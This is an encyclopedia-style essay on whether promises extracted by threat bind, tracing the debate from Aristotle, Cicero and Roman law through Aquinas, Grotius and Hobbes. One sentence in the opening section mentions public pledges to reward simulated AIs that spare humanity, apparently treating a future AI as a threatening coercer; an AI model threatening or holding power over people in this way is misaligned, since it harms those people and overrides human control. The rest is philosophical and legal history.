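# Whether Promises Extracted Under Threat Are Binding

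## What a coerced promise is and what is in dispute

A coerced promise is one that a person makes because someone threatens harm otherwise. In *On Coerced Promises*, the philosopher Eric Chwang describes a man he calls the mail-in mugger, who jumps out of the bushes with a gun and demands money. His victim convinces him that she is carrying none, so he threatens to kill her now unless she promises to mail him some tomorrow. She promises, and he lets her go. The next morning, safe at home, she has to decide whether she owes him anything.

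Robbers, kidnappers, pirates and conquering armies have all obtained promises by threat, and philosophers and lawyers have long disagreed about what the promiser owes once the danger has passed. Thomas Hobbes held in the mid-seventeenth century that such promises bind, while John Locke and David Hume held, for different reasons, that they do not. Modern courts agree with Locke and Hume to the extent that they will set aside a contract made under an improper threat, a ground lawyers call duress. Since 2007 people have also tried to placate a future AI by publicly pledging that humanity, if it survives, will reward simulated AIs that spare the humans. These pledges raise the same question, since someone would have to decide whether to keep them after the danger had passed.

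### The promise and the payment

Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house on Saturday. Before promising, he could spend the day as he liked. Now he owes his help to that friend in particular, whereas he owes it to everybody not to hit them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described this change as a shift of authority that lets the promisee decide, on one specific matter and for a time, what the promiser shall do. The promisee can also end the obligation by telling the promiser not to bother. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) reproduces T. M. Scanlon's principle of promise-keeping, which includes this release by requiring the promiser to perform unless the promisee consents to his not performing.

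The result looks odd when the promise is made to a mugger instead of a friend. If the victim's promise works in the ordinary way, a man who was ready to kill her now has a say over her money, and she cannot cancel the debt herself but must ask him to release her.

Philosophers disagree about where the obligation to keep a promise comes from. Some think that people have a power to bind themselves simply by saying so, and that they have it because it is valuable to them. Others trace the obligation to a social practice with rules, to the expectations that a promiser raises in someone else, or to a joint commitment between the two people. Several of these accounts require the promiser to act voluntarily. Scanlon's principle applies to a person who voluntarily leads another to expect something, and John Rawls, who thought of promising as a practice with rules much like those of a game, required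 a promise to be voluntary and deliberate. This requirement does not settle the mugger's case, because his victim understood her two options and chose the better one. Hobbes and his opponents disagree in large part about whether that is enough to make her promise voluntary.

The mugger's second demand is strange because, unlike taking $100 at gunpoint, it gets him only a promise of money. Chwang compares the mail-in mugger with an Oxfam representative who stops someone in the street and obtains a promise to post a donation. Chwang thinks the charity has much better reason to expect the money, because a coerced promise adds no moral reason to pay and is poor evidence that the victim intends to. The mugger may still be sensible to try, since asking takes little effort and some victims will believe they are bound.

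All this assumes that the mugger loses his power over her when she walks away. If he can credibly threaten to find her and kill her next week unless she pays, the case is an ordinary mugging spread over several days. She sends the money for the same reason she would have handed over her purse, and her promise makes no difference. To separate the coerced promise from the coerced act, Chwang stipulates that the mugger is leaving for his own country tomorrow and will never return. The promise must also be unenforceable in court, because if the mugger could sue, the threat of a legal penalty would replace the gun and he would again be forcing her to pay.

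Real cases are seldom this clear-cut. A released hostage may still fear the kidnapper's friends, and a defeated city usually has the victor's army nearby. When such people keep their promises, it is weak evidence that they felt bound, because fear would explain it just as well. Chwang concedes that the pure case is artificial. It is useful because it removes fear as a factor, leaving only the promise to consider.

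### Threats, offers and warnings

Much of the modern discussion goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 article "Coercion". In the simplified version of his analysis given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion, one person coerces another when he wants to keep her from making some choice and credibly tells her that he will attach a bad consequence to it, and she avoids the choice at least partly to escape that consequence. The mugger fits this description because he wants to keep his victim from refusing to promise, and the victim promises so that he will not shoot.

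Whether a promise is coerced depends partly on the victim's motive. Maximilian Kiener, in *Coercion*, describes a robbery victim who thinks the gun is a fake and hands over money out of pity for the robber. On the usual view, nobody has coerced this person, and a promise made out of pity would be an ordinary promise. Whether the mugger means to carry out the threat matters less. Nozick counted a successful bluff as coercion, according to *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on his article, so a mugger with an unloaded gun can coerce a victim who believes it is loaded.

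To threaten someone is to propose making her worse off unless she complies, and to make her an offer is to propose making her better off if she does. The words can be identical: a robber and a pharmaceutical company might both propose "your money or your life". One way to tell threats from offers, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to split the proposal into two conditional statements, then compare the outcome the recipient likes less with her situation as it would otherwise be. A mugger tells his victim that he will shoot if she refuses to promise him money and will not shoot if she promises. People do not normally get shot for declining to promise money to strangers, so the outcome of refusing is worse than her normal situation, and the proposal is a threat. A salesman of package holidays tells customers that they will get the holiday if they pay and will not get it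 if they don't. Going without a free holiday is normal, so the salesman has made an offer.

The test depends on what "otherwise" means. Philosophers call the situation used for comparison the baseline, and Nozick saw that it could be either what would normally happen (a statistical or predictive baseline) or what ought to happen (a moral baseline). The mugger's proposal is a threat on both baselines, since his victim neither expects to be shot nor deserves to be. The baselines give different results in Nozick's example of a slave whose owner beats him every morning for no reason. One day the owner says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave does a certain thing. The proposal is an offer compared with what normally happens, because the slave stands to gain, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because the owner should not be beating him at all.

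Nozick's answer was to use whichever baseline the person receiving the proposal prefers. The slave would prefer the one without beatings, so the owner is threatening him. That is the right result in this case, but it is not obvious why the victim's preference should decide the matter. Michael Gorr proposed letting the recipient's preference decide every case, including those where the two baselines agree. But customers would prefer free electricity, so on his proposal a power company would be coercing them if it cut them off for not paying their bills.

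Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book on coercion is still the usual starting point for scholars, used a moral baseline: a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which often comes down to whether it would violate her rights. He added that a threat coerces only if she has no reasonable choice except to give in. This second condition rules out the case of someone who signs away her house to save her flower bed from trampling. The threat is wrongful, but she could have let the flowers go. Both conditions hold for the mugger's victim, whichever baseline is used. The choice of baseline matters a good deal when a conqueror describes his terms as an improvement on the massacre that would otherwise have followed.

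In Chwang's terms, circumstances force some promises that nobody coerces, and these often bind like any other. Chwang's example is a diabetic who needs sugar quickly and promises to post a shopkeeper some money tomorrow in return for orange juice today. The diabetic may be as frightened as the mugger's victim and have as few alternatives. But the shopkeeper did not cause the illness, and refusing to sell would only leave the diabetic in the position the illness had already created. A surgeon who agrees a fee with a patient in an emergency is in the same position as the shopkeeper. If such promises did not bind, diabetics would be worse off, because no shopkeeper would have reason to give them juice on credit.

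Some cases fall in between. If the shopkeeper notices the symptoms and raises the price, he is exploiting the diabetic, and Chwang leaves open whether a promise to pay the higher price binds. If the surgeon already has a duty to treat every emergency without charge but demands a private fee first, a patient who refuses ends up worse off than he ought to be, so on a moral baseline the surgeon has made a threat. Nozick discussed a rescuer who sets conditions for saving a drowning man. The rescuer is making a threat if people normally save others from drowning, and an offer if they normally let them drown.

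David Zimmerman argued that some offers coerce. For example, an employer might offer a destitute islander a pittance while preventing anyone from building a boat to leave. The wage is better than starving, but the employer has blocked a better option. One can reply that stopping the boats is coercive and the wage is merely exploitative, at which point the disagreement may be mostly about words. The argument over coerced promises can proceed without settling it, because muggers and kidnappers make threats on any of these accounts.

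A warning differs from a threat. Scott Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, imagines a man who learns that someone plans to beat up a woman if she does a certain thing, and who tells her so. The news may weigh heavily on her, but he is reporting a danger that exists whether or not he speaks, while a threatener creates the danger. By the same reasoning, a doctor who tells a drinker that he will be dead within a year, and so gets him to promise to stop, has not coerced him.

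Threats are harder to distinguish from warnings when the speaker controls the harm. The handout on Nozick gives the example of an employer who announces that the business will close if the workers vote for a union. He is threatening them if he would rather stay open and has committed himself to closing only to sway the vote, but warning them if he would close anyway and only wants to inform them. The disputed case is the employer who would close anyway but makes the announcement to sway the vote. Nozick's reasoning suggests this is a warning, since the employer did not decide to close in order to make the union a worse choice. Critics can answer that the workers feel the same pressure either way.

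### Five questions

The question of whether a promise to a mugger is binding can mean at least five different things, and people on both sides of the dispute have switched from one meaning to another without saying so.

1. Is there a promise at all? If the mugger seizes the victim's hand and drags a pen across a contract, she has not signed anything. Kiener distinguishes physical coercion of this sort from coercion that works through a person's will, and the mail-in mugger uses the second: his victim speaks the words herself and knows what they mean. Some have argued that a promise is voluntary by definition, so that she has only gone through the motions of making one. Chwang assumes that she has made one. Her having no intention of paying would not show otherwise, because an insincere promise is still a promise.

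2. Does the threatener gain a right to performance? This is the authority that Hart described. If the mugger has it, he may demand the money, complain when it fails to arrive, and release the victim if he feels generous. If he lacks it, he has no more standing to complain than a stranger would.

3. Does the victim gain any reason to perform? The moral force of a promise is the additional moral reason to do something that comes from having promised it. The word "additional" is important. If the mugger turns out to have a starving child, his victim may have a good reason to send money, but she would have had that reason without promising anything. She could also gain a reason without his gaining a right, for instance if she owed it to herself to stand by her word. Prince Saprai (2019), in *Promising Under Duress*, describes the dominant view as a double denial: the coercer gets no right and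 the victim gets no new reason. Seana Shiffrin accepts the first denial and rejects the second for promises that the victim herself proposes. Saprai prefers the older view of Hobbes, on which the coercer does get a right.

4. Should a court enforce it? Courts take no interest in plenty of perfectly good promises, such as a promise to help a neighbour move. They might also have grounds to enforce a promise that has no moral force. A mugger who can count on a court to collect his money has a reason to let the victim live, and one who cannot may decide to shoot. On the other side, enforcement makes mugging pay, and if courts enforced only the promises that saved a life, muggers would have a reason to threaten lives. Chwang, who denies that coerced promises have any moral force, accepts that the law should perhaps enforce some of them to protect victims.

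5. Is it wise to be someone who keeps such promises? Here the choice is between policies or habits, and it comes before any particular mugger does. A woman whom everyone knows to keep her word, even to criminals, may be able to save her life with a promise when others could not. She is also a more attractive person to mug. Governments that refuse to bargain with hostage-takers face a similar choice, since a refusal may cost lives on one occasion and discourage the next kidnapping. Which policy does better depends on how often threats come and on how well the people making them can judge whom they are dealing with. Even if keeping such promises turned out to be the better policy, it would not follow that the mugger had a right to the money.

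## Pirates, oaths and the Roman law of fear, to 1625

### Aristotle's storm

Arguments over whether the mugger's victim promised voluntarily often go back to Aristotle, although he was not writing about promises. In the third book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he asked when people deserve praise, blame or pardon for what they do. One of his cases is a ship in a storm. Nobody voluntarily throws cargo overboard in normal conditions, but any sensible person will do it to save himself and the crew.

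Aristotle called acts like throwing cargo overboard to save a ship "mixed", and thought them closer to voluntary ones. When the man acts, he would rather lose the cargo than the ship, and Aristotle held that the moment of acting decides whether an act is voluntary. The movement also begins in the man himself, who could keep his arms still. Aristotle called an act "forced" only when the cause is external and the person contributes nothing, as when the wind carries him somewhere. He conceded that throwing cargo away might be involuntary in the abstract, because nobody would choose it for its own sake.

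Aristotle compared the storm to a tyrant who holds a man's parents or children and will kill them unless he does something shameful. The two cases are alike for Aristotle's purposes, because he was asking only about the person who gives in. They differ a good deal once there is a promise, because a mugger wants something and may ask for it later, whereas nobody gains from a storm or comes back to claim the cargo. So one can accept Aristotle's account of the ship, agree that the mugger's victim really did promise, and still deny that the mugger has a right to the money. Hobbes later used the ship example to argue that fear and freedom are compatible.

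Aristotle also distinguished whether an act is voluntary from whether to forgive it. He observed that people forgive someone who does wrong under pressure that nobody could bear, but that no threat excuses certain acts, such as killing one's mother.

### Regulus and the pirate

In *On Duties* (44 BC), Cicero did not think that people must always keep their promises. If a friend leaves a sword with you and then goes mad, for example, you should not give it back. Cicero also quoted the standing exception for agreements obtained by force or criminal fraud, which appeared in the edicts of the praetors, the magistrates in charge of Rome's civil courts.

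The Carthaginians captured the Roman consul Marcus Atilius Regulus in Africa. They sent him to Rome to arrange the return of some noble prisoners, after he had sworn to come back if the Romans refused. Regulus told the senate to refuse, arguing that the prisoners were young and capable officers and he was an old man. The senate took his advice, and he returned to Carthage knowing that his captors would torture him.

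Critics of Regulus argued that an oath extorted by an enemy should not bind. Cicero first replied that nobody can apply force to a brave man. This is a weak argument, since it would also oblige a brave man to keep a promise to pay a mugger. His better reply was that Carthage was a legitimate, declared enemy, and that Rome had a body of law, the fetial code, for dealing with such enemies. Regulus had no right to upset those arrangements by perjuring himself.

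Cicero wrote that a man who promises pirates a ransom for his life and then does not pay has deceived nobody, even if he swore an oath. He reasoned that a pirate is the common enemy of all rather than a lawful enemy, so nobody can share a binding pledge with him.

The difference between Regulus and the pirates' captive lies mostly in whom they swore to. Carthage belonged to a community of states that made war and peace under common rules, and pirates had put themselves outside it. Fear cannot explain the difference, because both men swore to people who had them in their power. But Cicero also appealed to the promiser's state of mind. An oath binds, he thought, if the person swearing it clearly understands that he is to perform it, and he introduced the pirate while making this point. The two tests can conflict. A captive who sincerely meant to pay the pirates meets the second test, but he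 owes them nothing because they are pirates.

The test of intention would also be easy to abuse, and Cicero condemned people who abused oaths. After the battle of Cannae, Hannibal let ten prisoners go to Rome on a similar oath to return. One of them went back to the camp almost at once, pretending to have forgotten something, and later claimed that this had fulfilled his promise. Cicero thought the trick made the perjury worse, and reported that the senate sent the man back to Hannibal in chains.

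Another of Cicero's stories fits neither test well. Pomponius, a tribune, was prosecuting Lucius Manlius, partly for banishing his son Titus from company. Titus came to the tribune's house at daybreak, drew a sword and threatened to kill him unless he swore to drop the case. Pomponius swore, then told the people what had happened and withdrew the prosecution. Titus was neither a foreign enemy nor a pirate, and his threat was unmistakable. Cicero told the story to show how seriously the Romans of that time took an oath. Similarly, he credited Regulus's return to Carthage to the age more than to the man. He most admired Regulus for arguing against his own release.

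### What the praetor would undo

Early Roman law offered little help to people in the position of Pomponius. Courts seldom looked behind the outward form of a legal act (du Plessis 1997, *Compulsion in Roman Law*). A judge could take fear into account in a dispute over a sale or a lease, because those agreements rested on good faith. In a dispute over a *stipulatio*, a formal promise, he could consider only what the written instructions for the case mentioned, and they did not mention threats. In about 71 BC a praetor introduced a remedy for fear (*metus*). One of its early uses was against supporters of the dictator Sulla, who had to return what they had taken by force and intimidation. By the second century AD the praetor's edict contained a general promise not to uphold anything done through fear.

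The jurist Paul held that someone who accepts an inheritance because of a threat does become heir. Accepting could be a serious mistake, since a Roman heir might take on debts larger than the estate. The heir would have refused if he had been free to, but in Paul's words, "coactus volui" (coerced, I nevertheless willed). So far he resembles Aristotle's man on deck. But Paul added that the praetor should restore the heir's power to refuse. The heir had made a real choice, and he could have it undone because of how the other person had obtained it.

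Roman law gave relief only to victims who feared a grave evil, such as death, imprisonment, slavery or rape. Fear of disgrace or annoyance did not count. The threat also had to be one that would move a person of very firm character, not just a timid one. Parents could rely on fear for their children because, as the jurist Paul noted, parents are more easily alarmed for their children than for themselves. These rules survive in the Digest, a sixth-century collection of legal writings that Scott (1932) translated into English in *The Digest or Pandects*.

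The danger had to be present and someone had to have caused it. A landowner who fled on hearing that armed men were coming had no claim under the edict, but one who left after they had entered his land did. The pressure also had to be wrongful, so a magistrate's lawful use of his powers did not count. A thief caught in the act could recover what he had paid to save his life, since his captor had no right to kill him unless the thief defended himself with a weapon.

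The jurist Pomponius, who is not known to be related to the tribune in Cicero's story, held that someone who takes payment for defending another person from robbers may keep it unless he caused the violence himself. His reason was that the defender has earned a fee for a service. Chwang's shopkeeper, who sells juice to a diabetic on credit, is in the same position.

A victim who had promised but not yet paid could plead fear as a defence if the other party sued, or ask the praetor to cancel the obligation. If he had already handed something over, he could sue for its return, and a defendant who refused to give it back had to pay four times its value if the victim had sued within a year. In an example from the Digest, a man who owes 40 gold pieces promises 300 under threat and pays them. Since he did owe the 40, his loss is 260, and he can recover four times that, or 1,040. A victim could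 even sue people who had threatened nobody but had ended up with the property.

According to du Plessis, the Romans never drew an explicit line between void and voidable agreements, and in practice they had little need to, because the victim could attack the transaction either way. Paul's remark about the heir suggests that a coerced promise was, in modern terms, voidable, meaning that it had effect until the victim cancelled it. But Paul also wrote that a dowry promised through intimidation creates no obligation at all, and the jurist Ulpian stated that nothing is so contrary to consent as force and fear.

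### Oaths sworn to robbers

Medieval theologians inherited the Greek account of the will and the Roman remedy, and had to reconcile them with the belief that an oath is also a promise to God. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas stayed close to Aristotle on whether a frightened person acts voluntarily. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion, he held that dragging a man by force leaves no room for his will, but that fear of a threat does not make his act involuntary.

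In the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas distinguished two obligations in a coerced oath, one to the person who forced it and one to God. Someone who swears under threat to pay a robber owes the robber nothing, because a person who uses force deserves to have the promise to him broken. But he still owes performance to God, in whose name he swore, and in conscience he should lose the money rather than break the oath. Once he has paid, he may sue to recover the money or report the robber to the authorities, even if he also swore not to.

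Under canon law, the law of the church, the pope could also release the promiser from an oath made under threat. Aquinas thought that popes who did this had lifted a real obligation for a good reason, not declared that the oath had lacked force from the start. Cicero, by contrast, held that an oath to a pirate created no obligation.

### The pope and Magna Carta

In June 1215 King John of England accepted Magna Carta at Runnymede, after rebellious barons had seized London. Pope Innocent III annulled it in a letter of 24 August, which Vincent (2015) prints in Latin and English in *Ten Letters on Anglo-Papal Diplomacy, July-September 1215*. The letter is a famous example of someone setting aside an agreement because of duress, but Innocent also gave several other reasons.

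Innocent did rely on fear, and in the language of the Roman jurists. He wrote that John had given in to "such violence and fear as might affect the most courageous of men", which is close to the Digest's test of whether the fear would move a man of firm character. He wrote that the barons had made war on their lord, occupied his lands and taken his capital, and that John had lost nearly everyone's support, but he did not describe a threat to John's life.

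Innocent also called the charter's terms shameful, unlawful and damaging to the king's rights. He objected that the barons had acted as judges in their own case after refusing a trial by their peers, a hearing before the pope, and arbitration by eight men, four from each side. John had surrendered England to the papacy in 1213 and received it back as a fief for 1,000 marks a year, so Innocent argued that the king could not change the government of the realm without papal permission. John had also vowed to go on crusade, and Innocent thought the settlement put the expedition at risk.

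These other grounds mattered because fear alone would not have supported what Innocent did. He declared the charter void for ever and forbade John to observe it, even if John wanted to. The Roman remedy existed for the victim's benefit, and at least in later Roman law, the victim could choose to stand by the agreement. An overlord protecting his own rights, or a pope protecting a crusade, could have a reason to overrule the king's wishes that a judge protecting a frightened man would not have. Vincent suspects that Innocent was alarmed chiefly by the clause that put John under the supervision of twenty-five barons and barred him from seeking an annulment. The annulment had little practical effect, since king, church and barons had all abandoned the charter before the letter reached them.

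In a second letter of the same date, Innocent urged the barons to give up the charter. He said that if they did, he would press John to grant freely whatever concessions justice required, and that the resulting settlement would be permanent.

### Grotius on the duty to release

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius brought most of these strands together in *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625). He thought of a full promise as something like a transfer of property, in which the promiser hands over a right to a thing or a portion of his own liberty. *The Law of Contract and Treaties*, a chapter in a modern companion to his work, traces a promise's binding force in his theory to the promiser's free will. Grotius argued in *On Promises* that a promise made from fear still binds, because the frightened promiser does consent, and he cited Aristotle's ship in support. He contrasted this with a promise based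 on a mistake, such as a father's promise to leave his estate to a nephew because he believes that his son is dead. The father consents only on the assumption that his belief is true, whereas the frightened promiser knows the facts and consents without any such condition.

In a later chapter, *On Good Faith Between Enemies*, Grotius explained that a promisee who obtained a promise through unjust fear must release the promiser, because he wrongfully damaged the promiser by extorting the promise and has to repair that damage. Extorting a promise of money therefore gives a mugger both a right to the money and a duty to give up that right.

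This makes a difference when someone other than the victim promises, though it can look like a roundabout way of saying that the victim owes nothing. Grotius held that a man who promises pirates a ransom for a captured friend must pay it, because nobody frightened him and he made the bargain voluntarily. The example is open to question, because the pirates were using the friend's danger to get the money, and the Roman jurists had allowed a parent to plead fear for a child. A father who ransomed his son might therefore have a remedy under the praetor's edict, while the friend in Grotius's example has none.

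A mugger is also unlikely to release his victim from her promise. Grotius held as a general rule that a promiser need not perform if the promisee already owes him as much or more, including for an injury. This may help the mugger's victim, who could set what he owes her against what she promised him without asking his permission. Grotius limited the rule, though, by holding that people who settle a dispute cannot afterwards claim compensation for the matter they settled.

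Grotius disagreed with Cicero about pirates. He argued that pirates are human beings, and that keeping agreements is part of the natural law that covers all human beings. He pointed out that Pompey had largely ended Rome's trouble with pirates by treaty, sparing their lives and giving them places to live if they abandoned piracy. Grotius also made a better argument for Cicero's side than Cicero had. Since anyone may punish such criminals, even with death, anyone may also strip them of lesser rights, including the right to have promises kept. He answered that a person who knowingly negotiates with a pirate has agreed to treat him as someone with rights, and cannot use the pirate's crimes as an excuse not to pay when payment falls due.

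Oaths remained a special case for Grotius, as they had been for Aquinas. He held that a sworn promise binds the promiser to God, even if it was made out of fear, but that this duty does not pass to his heirs with his property. Grotius added that other nations would not punish someone who broke a promise to pirates, even one made under oath, because they detested piracy so much.

Grotius set out a different rule for formally declared wars between sovereigns. Under the law of nations, which he took to rest on the common consent of states, a ruler could not escape the terms of a peace by pleading that he had agreed to them out of fear. Otherwise, Grotius argued, nobody could ever end a war. The rule covered only the ordinary fears of war, so a state could not seize an ambassador and hold him to what he then promised. Even where this rule applied, someone who had extorted a promise in an unjust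 war could not in good conscience keep what he had gained or demand performance unless the other side later gave new and free consent.

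## Hobbes's case that promises made from fear are valid, 1640 to 1651

Grotius held that a robber had a right to the money his victim had promised him, but also a duty to give up that right. Thomas Hobbes accepted the right but not the duty. He defended this view in three books written between 1640 and 1651, while England went through a civil war and executed its king.

Hobbes started from "the condition of mere nature", in which people live without government. In that condition, he argued, everyone has a right to whatever might help him stay alive, including other people's bodies, and nobody can commit an injustice. People escape from it by giving up some of these rights or transferring them to others. When two people transfer rights to each other, they make a contract. If one of them is to perform later and the other trusts him to do so, Hobbes called his promise a covenant. The mail-in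 mugger's victim has made a covenant because the mugger let her go at once and she is to post the money tomorrow.

### From a thief's hundred pounds to a prince's peace

Hobbes finished *The Elements of Law* in 1640. The work, now in volume 4 of *The English Works of Thomas Hobbes of Malmesbury*, considers a man who, in fear of death, promises to give a thief £100 the next day and not to expose him. Hobbes thought such a promise might be void, but never because the man made it out of fear. He saw no reason why an act done from fear should be less firm than one done from greed, since both are voluntary. If promises made in fear of death did not count, there could be no peace terms between enemies and no laws, because people consent to both out of that fear. Nor could captors trust a prisoner of war to go and find his ransom, so they would do better to kill him.

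Once there are laws, the answer can change. If the law forbids paying the thief, the man must refuse to pay. If the law allows payment, Hobbes thought the man owes the money, because an agreement to do something lawful creates an obligation even towards a thief.

Hobbes returned to the £100 in *De Cive* (1642), which appears in English in volume 2 of *The English Works of Thomas Hobbes of Malmesbury*. He repeated the points about laws and prisoners but replaced the greed comparison with a general test: a promise obliges when the promiser has received some benefit and both the promise and the thing promised are lawful. A man may lawfully give away his own property to save his life, so he may also lawfully promise it. This was an advance on the *Elements* because Hobbes now explained what creates an obligation, whereas the comparison with greed had shown at most that fear does not cancel one.

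In the fourteenth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes began with an enemy instead of a thief. He argued that someone who agrees, in the condition of mere nature, to pay an enemy a ransom or serve him in return for his life must keep the agreement. Prisoners of war must pay if their captors trust them to, and a weaker prince must keep a bad peace made with a stronger one out of fear, unless some new and just cause of fear arises. Hobbes turned last to the thief, arguing that even under a government, a man who has promised a thief money must pay it "till the civil law discharge" him. He no longer mentioned a promise to keep quiet about the crime, which had been the awkward part of the earlier examples. He may have had that promise in mind when he conceded that promises to thieves are sometimes void.

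The political theorist Daniel Luban (2024), in *Prisoner, Sailor, Soldier, Spy*, argues that Hobbes made far-reaching changes to his theory between the early works and *Leviathan* to make room for the claim that fear and liberty are compatible. Some of these changes appear in *Leviathan*'s chapter on contracts. The example of a peace between princes is new, and Hobbes moved his older argument that fear leaves people free to the chapter on liberty, and his argument that governments depend on promises made from fear to the chapter on conquest.

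### Why the captive owes the money

Hobbes first needed to show that fear does not make a promise involuntary. He defined the will as the last desire or aversion in a person's deliberation, the one on which he acts. By this definition, a robbery victim who weighs £100 against death and decides to promise has promised voluntarily. In *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, the twenty-first chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes wrote that "fear and liberty are consistent" and reused Aristotle's example of a man who throws his goods into the sea for fear the ship will sink. Hobbes thought the man does so very willingly and could refuse.

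Hobbes added the case of a man who pays a debt only because he is afraid of prison. Nobody stopped this man from keeping the money, so he paid it freely. This example supports Hobbes's argument better than the ship does, because Hobbes thought most people keep their agreements out of fear of the consequences. If acting from fear meant not acting freely, most people who obey the law or pay what they owe would not be acting freely.

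The captive has also received a benefit, his life, though whether it counts as one depends on the baseline. He is much better off than if he had been killed, but no better off than if the captor had never threatened him, as the captor ought not to have done. In the condition of mere nature, however, Hobbes recognised no such duty. The captor had as much right to kill as the captive had to resist, and in the *Elements* Hobbes allowed anyone who has another person in his power to take whatever security he likes. A captor who lets his prisoner go has therefore given up something he was free to do. He has also done no wrong that he must repair, so Grotius's reason for making him release the promiser does not apply.

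This argument works better for enemies at war than for a thief in a settled country, where the law has taken away the thief's right to kill. It is hard to see why sparing someone he had no right to harm should earn him £100. Part of the answer is Hobbes's peculiar view, in *De Cive*, that a person can injure only someone with whom he has an agreement. On this view, a robber damages his victim but injures the ruler, whose laws he had agreed to obey. Few readers will accept that robbing someone does her no injury, but if Hobbes is right, the victim has no injury claim of her own to set against the debt, as Grotius's rule on mutual debts might otherwise have let her do.

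In *Leviathan*, Hobbes put the last step in general terms. Whatever a man may lawfully do without being obliged to, he may lawfully promise to do out of fear, and he cannot lawfully break a lawful promise. Giving a thief money is normally lawful, so promising to do it is lawful and breaking that promise is unlawful. An opponent can accept that the victim did nothing unlawful by promising and still deny that she gave the thief a right. Hobbes's conclusion follows only if a promise made from fear transfers a right as any other promise does, so his argument depends heavily on the earlier claim that such a promise is fully voluntary.

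Hobbes held that promises to wicked people are binding too. Against those who would break faith with heretics, or with people who break faith themselves, he argued that any fault in the other party serious enough to excuse someone from an agreement should have stopped him from making it. In *De Cive*, he accused such promisers of contradicting themselves, since they make an agreement while regarding it as pointless. This is a poor argument against the mugger's victim, because her promise serves a purpose even if she never means to pay, which is to get her home alive.

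Aquinas and Grotius had held that a person who swears to a robber owes something to God, whatever he owes the robber. Hobbes replied that a covenant obliges if it is lawful and not otherwise, whether or not the promiser swears to it. He thought an oath only makes the promiser more afraid to break his word.

### How the law releases the victim

According to Hobbes, a covenant ends when the promiser performs it or the promisee forgives it. The mugger has not forgiven his victim, so it is unclear how a court could release her from her promise. Hobbes answers in *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, the twentieth chapter of *Leviathan*, that if the law forbids what she promised, she had no right to give it away and there was never a covenant. If the law allows it, the covenant is valid, and only a judgment by the sovereign (the person or assembly that rules) can free her from it.

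The sovereign can do this because, in Hobbes's theory, subjects authorise everything their sovereign does. The mugger is a subject too, so when the sovereign releases his victim from her promise, the mugger has in effect released her. Grotius had said that a robber ought to release his victim, and Hobbes let the state do it in the robber's name. Hobbes thought the mugger's victim owed the money until the law intervened, but in a country whose courts refuse to enforce promises made under threat, she could keep it on his view as well as on Locke's.

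### The captor has already performed

Hobbes did allow people to withdraw from some agreements in the condition of mere nature. When two enemies have agreed to disarm and neither has done so yet, either may withdraw if he reasonably suspects that the other will not disarm, because nobody can force the other to do so and whoever disarms first puts himself at his enemy's mercy.

A captive who has been released cannot use this rule to avoid paying the robber. He has good reason to distrust the robber, but the robber has already done his part by letting him go. In *De Cive*, Hobbes added that a captor who performs first shows that he takes the promise seriously, and that a captive who knows this and does not correct him shows that he means to commit himself.

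The suspicion must also come from something that happens after the agreement. Hobbes reasoned that a fear which did not stop a man from promising cannot excuse him from performing, so the captive cannot rely on the original threat. The weaker prince is more likely to find a new cause for fear. A captor's side of the bargain ends when he releases his prisoner, but a stronger prince must keep leaving his neighbour alone, and any new move by his army might give the neighbour a just cause of fear. Hobbes thought that sovereigns live in the condition of mere nature towards one another and that everyone in that condition judges his own fears, so a prince who wanted to escape a bad peace could probably find grounds.

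Hobbes was less clear about how an obligation to pay a ransom can exist without a government. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, he wrote that covenants become valid only once there is a power that can compel people to keep them. This seems to contradict what he said about ransoms one chapter earlier. The most likely explanation is that he was thinking of agreements that neither side has yet performed, since a few paragraphs later he treated separately the cases in which one side has already performed. But he also wrote that nothing is unjust where there is no commonwealth, and he did not explain how a prisoner who refuses to pay would then be acting unjustly.

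### What nobody can promise

Hobbes held that a captive may promise his money or his service, but that a promise not to defend oneself against force is always void. He reasoned that people give up rights to protect their lives, so nobody who seems to give up the right to resist death, wounds or imprisonment can mean it. In his view, a debtor can agree that his creditor may kill him if he does not pay, but he cannot agree not to resist.

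In *De Cive*, Hobbes argued that a promise not to resist being killed would oblige people to do the impossible, because people by nature choose the lesser evil, and resisting brings only a danger of death while not resisting brings certain death. He pointed out that states send criminals to execution under armed guard, which they would not need to do if they trusted anyone to submit. For Hobbes, then, a captive who fails to pay his ransom has broken a valid covenant, but he may still fight if the captor comes after him.

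### Conquest and obedience

Hobbes applied this argument to governments as well as ransoms. In *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, he described two ways a government can begin. People may choose a sovereign because they fear one another, or they may submit to a conqueror because they fear him. Since they act from fear in both cases, he argued, anyone who thinks fear voids a covenant must conclude that nobody in any commonwealth has a duty to obey.

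For Hobbes, a conqueror gains the right to rule when the defeated promise to obey him in return for their lives and bodily liberty, not when he wins the war. In *A Review, and Conclusion*, the closing chapter of *Leviathan*, he wrote that a man who is killed or put in chains is "overcome" but not "conquered". A chained prisoner is still an enemy and may escape if he can, or even kill his captor, without injustice. A man who has submitted may be just as afraid of death, but the victor has accepted his promise and trusted him to walk about freely.

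In *Hobbesian Slavery* (2018), Luban notes that Hobbes repeatedly insists that slaves, unlike everyone else, keep an unlimited right to resist by force. He told Alexander Collin, in an interview on the 2024 article, that Hobbes was not protesting against slavery. Hobbes regarded slavery as a relationship of pure force, in which masters and slaves have an equal right to use violence.

Hobbes also set out when a subject may change sides. An ordinary subject is free to submit once the enemy's forces control his means of living and his old ruler can no longer protect him. A soldier must wait until his own side can no longer keep an army in the field and supply him. For Hobbes, the conqueror's cause need not be just. If English kings owed their title to the goodness of William the Conqueror's cause, he wrote, there might be no duty of obedience left anywhere in the world. Many English people faced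 the question of submission in 1651, two years after the execution of Charles I, when they had to decide whether to obey the men who had defeated him. Locke later denied that an unjust conqueror gains any right from the promises of the defeated.

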